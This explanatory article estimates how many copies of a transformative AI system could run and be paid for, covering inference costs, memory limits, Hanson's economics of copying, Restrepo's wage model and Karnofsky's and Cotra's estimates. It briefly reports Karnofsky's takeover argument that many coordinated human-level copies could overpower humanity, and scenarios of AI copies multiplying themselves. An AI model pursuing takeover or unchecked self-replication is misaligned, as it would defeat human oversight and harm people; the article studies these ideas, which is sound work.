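# How many copies of a transformative AI system would be run, and what would pay for them

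## What a copy of an AI system is and what it costs to run

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Much of the economic case for expecting such a change is that AI can be copied. A company that has trained one capable AI model can run many copies of it at once, each doing different work, while a new skilled worker takes some twenty years to raise and educate. Computing hardware limits how many copies can run, and the earnings from their work limit how many are worth paying for. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, collected several forecasts of the number, which range from 100,000 to 3 trillion.

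The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses it for AI that brings about a transition of that size. Under the paper's more detailed test, AI would qualify if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if AI-based surveillance or weapons drove the transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, unaided, the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. It must do these tasks at roughly the cost of employing people, so a system that could do most jobs at ten times the wage would not meet this last condition.

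Karnofsky's test doesn't require consciousness or the full range of human abilities. Writers have since used the term "transformative AI" more loosely. *Defining unpacking transformative AI* notes that some apply it to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, which is a much weaker claim.

A copy is one running stream of work by a trained model. An agent is a copy that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two effects of duplication that a count of copies leaves out. A firm that improves one agent can pass the improvement to all the others. But if many firms run the same agent, its mistakes are likely to recur across those firms and do not average out as the mistakes of separate people would.

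### A fixed cost and a running cost

A model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training text, a rule that *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses in its forecasts. Running the trained model, called inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training therefore takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on three times as many tokens. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and its copies together use about the same amount to process 30 trillion tokens.

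The developer pays for training once and can then duplicate the trained model by copying a file. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 500 gigabytes in a compact number format. However, every token from every copy requires new computation, so the cost of running copies grows with use. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) observes that total spending on running models has come to rival, and in some cases exceed, the original cost of training them.

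Copies running together are far cheaper than a copy running alone. The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, and the chip has to fetch them from there to produce even one token. For a single session it spends nearly all its time fetching. Once the weights have arrived, though, the chip can apply them to the next token of many sessions at once, a technique called batching. Erdil expresses the time for one such step as

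time per step = max(p × P / B, 2 × P × b / F)

where P is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each occupies, B the speed of the memory in bytes per second, b the number of sessions in the batch and F the chip's FLOP per second. The left-hand term is the time for fetching, and it does not depend on b. The two terms are equal when b = p × F / (2 × B). An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and, by Erdil's figures, needs some 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory, or about 3.3 terabytes per second. With two bytes per parameter the break-even batch comes to about 300 sessions. Up to that point an additional session costs almost nothing, and beyond it each one slows the rest.

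This is a best case for short texts, but the pattern holds in practice. *Minions* (2025) puts the break-even batch size above 100 for most models and hardware, and *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that the cost of an output token varies by a factor of 10 to 48 depending on how full the batch is. A copy therefore has no fixed price, and a busy provider can run one for a small fraction of what a hobbyist with a private chip would pay.

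### The counting formula

Most estimates of the number of copies divide the arithmetic available by the arithmetic that one copy uses:

N = C × u / (f × r)

The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Computing capacity, in FLOP per second | 10^21 (one million H100-equivalents at 10^15 each) |
| u | Share of that capacity usefully employed | 10% |
| f | FLOP per token, about twice the active parameters | 2 × 10^11 (10^11 active parameters) |
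| r | Tokens per second for each copy | 10 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. A model's "active" parameters are the ones it uses for a given token; many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. The useful capacity is 10^20 FLOP per second and each copy uses 2 × 10^12, so 50 million copies can run at once, or 50 per chip. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so one copy costs 4 cents an hour. Market prices give a similar figure. Erdil cites a 2024 price of 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, which comes to about 3 cents an hour at 10 tokens per second.

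The example's inputs are realistic but not known precisely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Only part of that capacity serves users. In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share for running models at around 44%, assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30%, and guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Those last two ranges alone move the example's answer between 8 million and 300 million copies.

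*Counting AGIs* describes the shortcut that Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used to reach his figure. He took GPT-4's training run to be 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and assumed that OpenAI could use the same chips to run the model. At 10^12 FLOP per token, they would produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. This method doesn't require a guess at u, because it starts from the computing speed the chips actually achieved in training. But it assumes they would achieve the same speed when serving users, and generating text one token at a time usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does.

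The hardware fixes the product N × r, so the same million chips could run 50 million copies at 10 tokens per second or 5 million at 100. A number of copies therefore means little without their speed. The rate r also has to include the tokens that a copy reads as well as those it writes. Epoch AI models a typical request as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. If the chips had to process all of that input afresh, a copy writing 10 tokens per second would handle 90 in total, and the chips could run fewer than 6 million such copies instead of 50 million. Providers avoid much of this work by storing the results of processing text that the model has already read.

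### Why long contexts make memory the limit

A session's context is all the text it is working with, including instructions, documents and earlier steps. The model stores intermediate results for every token of context in a KV cache so that it does not have to compute them again. All the sessions in a batch share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache. The cache grows in proportion to the context, and the chip must read all of it to produce each new token.

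This gives a second ceiling on the number of copies:

N ≤ (M − W) / (k × L)

Here M is the total memory, W the memory the weights occupy, k the bytes of cache per token of context, and L the context length in tokens. The number that can run is the smaller of the two results. Epoch AI works through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open trillion-parameter model whose cache takes about 265 mebibytes (278 million bytes) at 8,500 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes per token.

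Suppose the model in the example has a cache of the same size. One million H100s have 80 million gigabytes of memory, or 1.6 gigabytes for each of the 50 million copies even if the weights took no room. That is enough for a context of about 49,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, a length that coding agents easily reach, the cache takes 4.2 gigabytes and fewer than 20 million copies fit. At a million tokens, the most that several leading models accepted in the spring of 2026, fewer than 2.5 million fit. An agent waiting for a tool to finish still takes up its share of memory, unless the operator moves the cache to slower storage.

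Memory speed also limits how fast each session can run. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, so a chip with full memory can give each session at most about 40 tokens per second, even if its processors are mostly idle. This appears as a low u in the counting formula.

Some designs shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, stores one compressed vector per token in each layer instead of separate entries for every part of its attention mechanism. Erdil notes that this saves a lot of memory but quadruples the arithmetic of attention, so with long contexts, arithmetic can limit such models before memory speed does. The value of f then rises well above twice the active parameters. Long contexts therefore reduce the number of copies whether the limit is memory, as is usual, or arithmetic.

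The effect is large enough that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* measures its supply of research agents by memory bandwidth rather than raw processing power. In Epoch AI's model of the world's newest Nvidia chips, output falls fortyfold as prompts lengthen from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nvidia reports 1.4 coding agents per H200 chip, a version of the H100 with more memory, on a benchmark that requires 30 tokens per second. Even allowing for the benchmark's higher speed and different model, that is far below the example's 50 copies per chip, which is best read as an upper limit for light work with short texts.

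### From copies to workers

A digital worker is the amount of AI work that matches one full-time employee, counted only on tasks the AI can do. The simplest way to convert copies into digital workers is by hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a copy that runs continuously supplies 168 / 40 = 4.2 times an employee's hours. Fifty million copies would therefore supply the hours of 210 million employees, provided there is work for them at all hours.

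Speed and quality can change the factor a lot in either direction. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens per second, which would make a copy at 10 tokens per second slightly faster than a person. But a model may need many more tokens than a person for the same result. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 10 tokens per second, a copy would need between 3 and 28 hours per task. Running nonstop for a week, it would do the work of 0.15 to 1.5 employees, so the 50 million copies would equal roughly 8 to 76 million digital workers.

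Other forecasters expect copies to be much faster than people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. Speed helps when one step of a project has to wait for another. But faster copies use chips that could otherwise run a larger number of slower ones, so a count based on 10 tokens per second cannot also be multiplied by 100 for speed.

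### Could run, would pay, would be used

Arguments about AI labour often conflate three questions: how many copies could be run, how many would be profitable to run, and how many users would adopt. *Counting AGIs* does this when it argues that, if copies are cheap enough to run by the hundreds of millions, "sudden and ubiquitous transformation" would follow. Cheap hardware makes it possible to run the copies, but it does not create customers for them.

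The number of copies that could run depends on chips, memory and model design, and the two formulas give a rough estimate. The number that would be profitable to run depends on how much one more copy earns compared with what it costs. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competing owners would keep making copies until no profit was left. On some tasks, the gap between earnings and costs is currently wide: Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a debugging job for $1 to $10 that might earn an engineer $50 to $100. But the fifty-millionth copy will probably do less valuable work than the first, and may also cost more to run. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that demand for tokens was growing by roughly ten times a year and supply by 3.4 times. If that continues, the price of chips will rise above $2 an hour.

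People and organisations may leave a profitable tool unused for years while they learn about it, test it and rearrange their work around it. Software developers are among the heaviest users of AI, but in a mid-2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, which Epoch AI cites, only about 47% of them used it every day.

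## Robin Hanson's argument that copies are made until the profit is gone

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that if owners can copy a worker as they copy a file, they will keep making copies until the last one earns no more than it costs to run. He uses this argument to predict how many copies would be profitable, what would happen to wages, and how fast the economy would grow.

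Hanson made this argument about simulated human brains, not language models. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) supposes that researchers learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses and cells, long before they understand how the whole brain works. They could then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the resulting model on a computer. The model would respond to the world much as the original person did. Hanson called such a model an upload and later an emulation, or "em". A copy of an experienced lawyer would need no training, so the number of emulated workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them.

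### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start with no job and no possessions. She agrees if the copy could expect to earn enough for a life worth living. When wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a gift, because it can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings.

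Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wage a little. The lawyer's reasoning still holds at the new wage, so she keeps copying herself until the wage reaches her minimum. Other emulated lawyers may refuse to copy themselves, but that makes little difference as long as the willing ones are too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. Lenders speed up the process by looking for capable candidates who will work for very little. Eventually all contract lawyers, human or emulated, earn roughly the lowest wage that any willing emulation accepts, and a large share of them are copies of one person.

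*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) estimates that with 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds available, almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would cover the computer, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems (brain emulations) to compete for the work. The training share soon becomes trivial as copies are made, since $10 million spent on training comes to $10 each for a million copies. Pay for rare talent would mostly disappear too, because an owner can copy a brilliant em as easily as a dull one. According to a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, an em economy would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours does.

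### Free entry and the single seller

A demand curve makes the argument exact. Suppose that the wage w falls as the number of workers N rises:

w = A × N^(-0.4)

Here A stands for the overall strength of demand. The curve is a textbook simplification and doesn't come from Hanson. It describes an economy in which the amount of capital is fixed and capital receives 40% of income, so each doubling of the workforce lowers the wage by about 24%.

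If a copy costs c to run, one more is profitable as long as w exceeds c. Under free entry, where anyone can rent the chips and the model, owners stop only when the two are equal:

A × N^(-0.4) = c, so N = (A/c)^2.5

A tenfold fall in running cost therefore multiplies the number of copies by 10^2.5, or about 316.

That multiple depends heavily on the exponent. The growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) gives labour a smaller role, and with other inputs fixed its wage falls as N^(-0.75). A tenfold fall in cost then yields only 22 times as many copies. Demand for AI today may respond even less to price. The earlier formula implies a price elasticity of 2.5, so a 1% fall in price raises use by about 2.5%. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes elasticity as medium for consumer chat services, relatively low for business software and extremely low for uses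 such as robotics and medical diagnosis. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold fall in cost would only triple the number of copies. But these descriptions cover AI's existing customers, and demand would be considerably more responsive if copies also took over work that people do now, as Hanson's do.

A developer that alone owns the model has a reason to stop earlier. Its revenue is w × N = A × N^0.6, and each additional copy lowers the price of all the others. Revenue from one more copy is therefore only 0.6 × A × N^(-0.4). Setting this equal to c gives

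N = (0.6 × A/c)^2.5 ≈ 0.28 × (A/c)^2.5

At any given running cost, the single developer runs 28% as many copies as a competitive market would and charges 67% more than that cost. When the cost falls tenfold, it runs 316 times as many copies as before, just as a competitive market would.

A leading AI company with a few comparable rivals falls between these cases. In the Cournot model, the standard model of such a market, each company chooses how many copies to run while taking its rivals' numbers as given. With n equal companies, the total number of copies is (1 − 0.4/n)^2.5 times the competitive number.

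| Developers | Copies, as a share of the competitive number | Price above running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 67% |
| 2 | 57% | 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 15% |
| 5 | 81% | 9% |

Three companies are enough to remove most of the monopolist's restraint. If companies sold identical work and undercut one another's prices, two would be enough to push the price down to cost. Collusion would move the number of copies back towards the monopolist's 28% of the competitive number, and it may not require an agreement between people. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have held prices above the competitive level in repeated experiments. An open model would limit what the leader can charge. If customers could get the same work from an open model at 30% above the leader's running cost, the leader could charge no more than that, and copies would reach at least 52% of the competitive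 number.

The single-seller calculation also assumes that everyone pays the same price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that buyers cannot store or resell tokens, so a developer can charge a bank more than a student without the student reselling to the bank. A developer that could charge each customer exactly what the work was worth to them would run as many copies as a competitive market would, and keep the gains for itself.

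The price can't stay at running cost for long, because nothing would then pay for training the next model. In the Cournot model with n companies, each company's margin over running cost is 0.4/n² of the industry's sales. If the industry sold $100 billion a year and each company spent $4 billion a year keeping a leading model up to date, three companies would cover their costs and a fourth would not. These figures are illustrative, but they show that free entry can end with only a few developers, each charging more than running cost. Hanson allowed for this in 1994. He compared trained uploads to software that sells well above the cost of another copy, and expected some families of copies to control prices by centralising their decisions about copying.

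### From copying to growth

Hanson's 2001 paper puts the argument into a standard growth model. Output depends on technology, labour, ordinary capital and computers, with exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers. Machines that can do human jobs count as labour. Investors start to build them once the human wage exceeds what such a machine has to earn, which is

price of the machine × (interest rate + rate at which its price is falling)

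If interest is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, a $10,000 machine has to earn about $4,000 a year to break even, mostly because it loses value so quickly. Once competition has pushed the wage down to that level, the wage follows the price of computers and also halves every two years.

With 1% annual growth in technology and 1.5% in population, the model's growth rate is

growth = (1% + h × 1.5% + m × 35%) / (0.5 − m)

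where h is the exponent on human labour, m the exponent on computers, and 35% the yearly rate that corresponds to prices halving every two years. Before machines can replace people, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02, and output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards machines take over the whole labour term, so h is zero and m is 0.27. Growth then jumps to 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months. If people keep a labour exponent of 0.05 because some customers insist on human service, doubling takes 27 months.

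The result leans on the price of computers. If it halved every four years, the same formula would give growth of 25%.

Hanson's later forecasts are of much faster growth. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) argues that today's economy can build machines quickly but cannot raise skilled workers as fast, so each additional machine adds less than the one before. An em economy avoids this problem because it makes both at factory speed, and it could double in a month, a week or less. *The Age of Em* estimates a doubling time of a few weeks, based on how long factories take to produce their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates.

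The trend is weak evidence because it consists of only three eras (foraging, farming and industry). Hanson's 2001 paper also cites an earlier projection from the trend, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. No such switch has happened. The 2001 model at least shows which assumptions produce its result, and Hanson chose most of them to be conservative.

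### Whether AI copies replace whole workers

An em is a close substitute for a person in nearly every job that doesn't need a body. For this reason, Hanson calls ems an "all-or-nothing" technology in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, and expects them to displace almost all human workers quickly once cheaper hardware gives them the advantage. Current AI models do some of the tasks in a job well and others badly, so the free-entry condition applies to each task separately. Copies compete away the profit on debugging or translation, while the person who supervises the work may become more valuable.

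Hanson's 2001 paper has a second model for this case, which ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. As computing gets cheaper, machines take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then move up the ranking. Good work in one job raises the value of the others, so wages rise with output as long as machines do a modest share of the jobs. This can reverse quickly. In Hanson's example, people's advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

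If people's advantage in the jobs at the top of the ranking has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, but wages could keep rising if that advantage has no limit and rises quickly enough. Neither theory nor the record of AI models so far settles which case is right.

Hanson's case is also stronger for AI copies than for ems because the emulated lawyer won't work for less than it needs for a life worth living, while the owner of an AI model has to pay only for chips and electricity. But Hanson noted in 1994 that a large family of copies thinks alike, which is a handicap in creative trades. The value of another copy would fall faster in those trades than in contract law, where uniform work can be an advantage.

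### Capital, chips and electricity

The formula for N holds capital fixed. If capital doubles, A rises by a factor of 2^0.4 and the competitive number of copies doubles. Copies and capital can therefore grow at the same rate without lowering the wage, as they do in Hanson's fast-growing em economy.

In the short run, though, companies might add copies faster than they can build offices, laboratories and factories. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that physical capital could then be scarce, so that each additional worker adds little and human wages fall, possibly below what a person needs to live. Hanson's 2001 model leaves this stage out because it assumes that investors can produce every kind of capital instantly. Hanson accepts that raw materials and land will run out eventually but expects an em economy to grow enormously first.

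The running cost can also change. If the world's chips can run fewer than (A/c)^2.5 copies, customers bid up the rent on chips until it absorbs the difference between w and c. The profit from copying then goes to the owners and makers of chips. Market power among developers also matters less, since a single developer would leave chips idle only if the world's chips could run more than 28% of the competitive number of copies. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing faster than supply, which suggests that chips are currently the tighter limit.

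Even if chips become cheaper, the cost of electricity still limits the number of copies. In *The Age of Em*, ems spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, so a tenfold fall in hardware prices alone reduces the running cost by only 45%. The number of copies then grows by a factor of about 4.5, compared with 316 if the whole running cost fell tenfold.

### Whether law or the owners would limit copying

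Hanson expected voters to want a ban on uploading. His 1994 article argues that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban would only delay uploading until some other country allowed it, and that covert copying might continue even under a worldwide ban. He preferred to tax copies and give the proceeds to people who lose income. In the free-entry formula, a tax equal to the running cost doubles c and cuts the number of copies by 82%.

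*The Age of Em* concedes that strong global coordination could limit the number of copies, but says this would require strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage. Large-scale copying of AI is probably easier to monitor than Hanson's covert uploads, because it takes big data centres and only a few companies hold the leading models. Theft would undo much of that advantage, because whoever steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Hanson gave a similar warning about uploads, that one who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies.

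Caplan accepted brain emulation for the sake of argument but objected on Econlib (2016) that owners would copy the most compliant workers. This would barely change Hanson's numbers, since compliant workers are cheaper to employ, but any surplus would go to the owners rather than the ems. Caplan's version fits AI more closely, because AI companies already train their models to follow instructions.

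Copying could even continue after it stops benefiting anyone. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. If some machines tend to multiply faster than the rest and buyers can't tell them apart, those machines take over, and human consumption falls to zero in every stable outcome. The owners in Hanson's argument would stop long before that, because they make a copy only if it earns at least what it costs.

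### Restrepo's wage in units of computing

Hanson does not expect ordinary people to end up poor. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan restates a conclusion he and Hanson reached together, that people will consume well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to subsist. But Hanson expects human wages to fall along with machine wages, so people would live on what they own.

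Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, reaches a different result for wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which people or computing can do any piece of work, and each piece takes a known amount of computing. As computing grows, the economy automates all the work that has to expand for growth to continue, such as producing energy or advancing science. One person's labour is then worth exactly the computing it saves:

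wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to replace the person's work

The relevant units of computing are those needed for the most computing-intensive work the person can do. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 and rents for $2 an hour in the example used earlier, so replacing a brain would take 10 to 1,000 chips and support a wage of $20 to $2,000 an hour. If the copy in that example, which cost 4 cents an hour to run, could do everything a person does, the person's wage would also be 4 cents an hour.

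Restrepo agrees with Hanson that the cost of a machine replacement caps human pay and that labour's share of total income falls to zero, but the fall could take a long time to begin. Using an estimate from early 2023, Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains, in a world of about eight billion people. Labour's share would start to shrink soon only if AI can do human work with far less computation than a brain uses, as current models do for some tasks.

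They disagree about the total paid in wages. Restrepo argues that it cannot fall below its pre-AI level. A representative group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and earn their old wages, so a competitive economy has to pay workers as a whole at least that much. Individual workers can still lose, and how suddenly depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, automation spreads gradually, but if the limit is software, a worker's pay can drop overnight when AI masters the last task that only people could do.

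Wages fall in Hanson's model because production also needs ordinary capital, and the machine workers compete for it. The zone without AI would also need buildings and tools, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production depends on other finite resources, though he expects AI to expand the supply of many of them. Even then, he reasons, the total of wages and income from those resources would still rise, which is close to Hanson's view that people would do well as owners.

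Restrepo is more pessimistic than Hanson about pay for work that customers want a person to do. In Hanson's model, wages can rise with the economy if customers keep preferring human service. Restrepo's model caps pay even for this work, because he assumes that enough computing can make up for the absence of a person, for instance with an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly and never tires. That assumption is plausible when the customer wants a result such as better health, but much less plausible for a football match or a concert, where the audience pays to see people perform.

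## Holden Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies

Hanson's free-entry formula gives the number of copies that would be profitable, but a developer also needs the chips to run them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, pointed out that anyone who has just trained a large model must have had many chips. In a 2022 blog post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He used "human-level" to mean that the system could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.

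Karnofsky wrote the post to warn about AI takeover. He wanted to show that AI systems with ordinary human abilities could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. A rough figure was enough for this, and he put the calculation in a footnote.

### The arithmetic and where its inputs come from

Karnofsky assumes that the system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run at human speed:

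10^30 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

The footnote rounds this to 300 million. The result is in copy-years, so the same amount of computing could run 317 million copies for a year or 1.16 billion copies for 100 days. Karnofsky compares the number of copies with 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which is about 5 billion people. This compares the number of copies with the number of people, but a copy that never stops works 4.2 times an employee's hours. 317 million copies would therefore supply the hours of 1.3 billion full-time employees, about a quarter of that population.

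Karnofsky adapted both inputs from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the training cost of a transformative model by comparing it with biological quantities such as the brain's computing speed. Karnofsky supposes that the system arrives around 2036, which is early by Cotra's forecast. He describes 10^30 FLOP as about ten times what she expects to be available by then.

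Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy is harder to reconcile with Cotra's report. He calls 10^14 FLOP per second about a tenth of the report's central estimate. That fits Cotra's figure for the human brain, 10^15, but her central figure for a transformative model is 10^16, because she adjusts for how sophisticated 2020 designs seemed compared with the brain. At 10^16 FLOP per second, the compute Karnofsky assumes for training would run only 3.2 million copies for a year.

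Karnofsky adds that the report's central assumptions would give a larger number than his, because they also require more compute for training. This is true over most of the report's range. Cotra's median training requirement runs from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the "horizon length", which is roughly how long a model must work before its result can be evaluated in training. At 10^16 FLOP per second, the shortest horizons give 32 million copy-years and the longest give 317 trillion.

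Cotra's formula explains why the range is so wide:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing speed of the running model, H is the horizon length in seconds, and K × P^α is the number of horizons that a model with P parameters has to train on. Dividing by F gives the copy-seconds that the training budget would buy, and F cancels out:

copy-seconds = H × K × P^α

In total, the copies can therefore work for as long as the model spent in training, measured at human speed. By estimating 317 million copy-years, Karnofsky in effect assumes that the model needs 317 million years of experience to learn what a person learns in a few decades. F still matters indirectly, since a model that does more computing usually has more parameters and needs more training. Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

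Developers may reach 10^30 FLOP earlier than Karnofsky supposed. In a 2025 review described in the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). *Counting AGIs* uses Epoch AI's projection of the largest possible training runs to estimate that they will pass 10^30 FLOP in 2034.

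### What the copies were expected to do

Karnofsky expects the company that owns the system to start by having some copies research how to use computing power more efficiently, so that more copies can run on the same chips. Others would develop valuable intellectual property, such as trading strategies and new technologies. He compares their skills with those of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. The company would spend the earnings on more hardware, and the number of copies could soon reach billions.

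Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives a fuller account, in which an imaginary company, Magma, trains a single general model, Alex, to do the desk work of a scientist or engineer. Magma then deploys "hundreds of thousands or millions" of copies, at most a hundredth of Karnofsky's number. The copies mainly research products such as computer chips, robots and AI training software.

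The copies increase their own number by designing more efficient chips, finding ways for Alex to need less computation, and earning money that Magma can spend on hardware. Cotra's sources of this money include better products for customers, improvements in logistics, trading and drug research. Karnofsky also includes research and trading, but he mentions only new technologies where Cotra names product development.

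Neither Karnofsky nor Cotra estimates what the copies would earn from this work. Both mention trading only briefly, and neither argues that the markets could support so many traders. The omission matters more for Karnofsky's number than for Cotra's, because on the demand curve used earlier for Hanson's argument, going from 1 million copies to 317 million would cut each copy's earnings by 90%.

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and reaches 40% of its peak speed, 10^30 FLOP costs about $1.4 trillion. The company would have to spend that much on training, and the same amount again to run the copies for a year. Each copy would cost $4,400 a year, far less than any scientist's salary, but someone would still have to find $1.4 trillion worth of work for the copies in that year.

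Cotra calls the Magma story highly simplified. She expected slower progress, with more specialised models that keep learning while in use. Her 2020 report also lists more modest jobs for models trained on short tasks, including customer service, personal assistance, help with research and routine coding. She thought such models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour.

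### A simpler rule for language models

Language models allow a similar estimate without any assumption about brains. At six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each generated one, the budget for training a model with P parameters on D tokens buys

6 × P × D / (2 × P) = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out, just as F did in Cotra's formula. If training lasts T seconds and each copy produces r tokens per second, the training cluster can run

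N = 3D / (T × r)

copies at once. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The budget buys 45 trillion tokens, and the cluster can produce 5.2 million per second, which is enough for about 520,000 copies at 10 tokens per second.

Karnofsky's number is far higher because his system needs far more training. At 10 tokens per second, 45 trillion tokens would keep only 143,000 copies running for a year, compared with his 317 million. To reach his number at that rate, a developer would need about 2,200 times as much training data, or 33 quadrillion tokens.

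A larger training budget raises the number of copies only part of the way to Karnofsky's estimate. Under the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, a developer gets the best result from a fixed training budget by using about 20 tokens per parameter. With 10^30 FLOP, that means training a model of 91 trillion parameters on 1.8 quadrillion tokens. The same amount of compute would then run 17 million copies for a year, about an eighteenth of Karnofsky's number.

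Even 1.8 quadrillion tokens may be more text than developers can find. When Karnofsky's post appeared, one reader doubted that language models could ever train on more than 1,000 times as much data as GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the limit would be 300 trillion. After a 100-day training run on that much text, the cluster could run about 10 million copies at once. If developers then made their models larger without finding more text, the copies would be more capable, but there would be no more of them. However, repeated text and text written by AI also count towards D, so a shortage of human writing would not necessarily limit the number of copies permanently.

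OpenAI's actual output has been close to what the rule implies. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and the compute used to train one could have generated about 30 trillion. Altman's figure equals the output of 116,000 copies running continuously at 10 tokens per second. His figure is uncertain, though, as *Counting AGIs* uses estimates of ChatGPT's traffic to derive about 9 million tokens per second for 2024, nearly eight times as many.

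### Finnveden's lower bound for the world

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), Lukas Finnveden used the same reasoning to estimate how many copies the whole world could run. If a model with P parameters is trained for T seconds on m tokens per parameter, then D, the total number of training tokens, is m × P, and the training cluster can produce 3 × m × P / T tokens per second. With m at 20, a model of 100 trillion parameters trained over a year gives about 200 million tokens per second. Finnveden also allowed for horizon length. If each piece of training data were an hour long and training took three months, the figure would rise to about a trillion.

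For his lower bound, Finnveden put the world's graphics and AI chips at 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second and assumed that a quarter of them would run the new system. He imagined training the system on the same chips for a year. At 50% utilisation and 20 training tokens per parameter, it would have about 11 trillion parameters, and the chips could produce 23 million tokens per second. That is enough to run roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each, or 2.3 million at 10.

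The bound works because, if developers reach human-level AI with a smaller training run and a much smaller model, each copy needs less computing power and the same chips can run more copies. Finnveden thought a quarter of the world's chips was probably too generous, since many don't have enough memory for the larger model.

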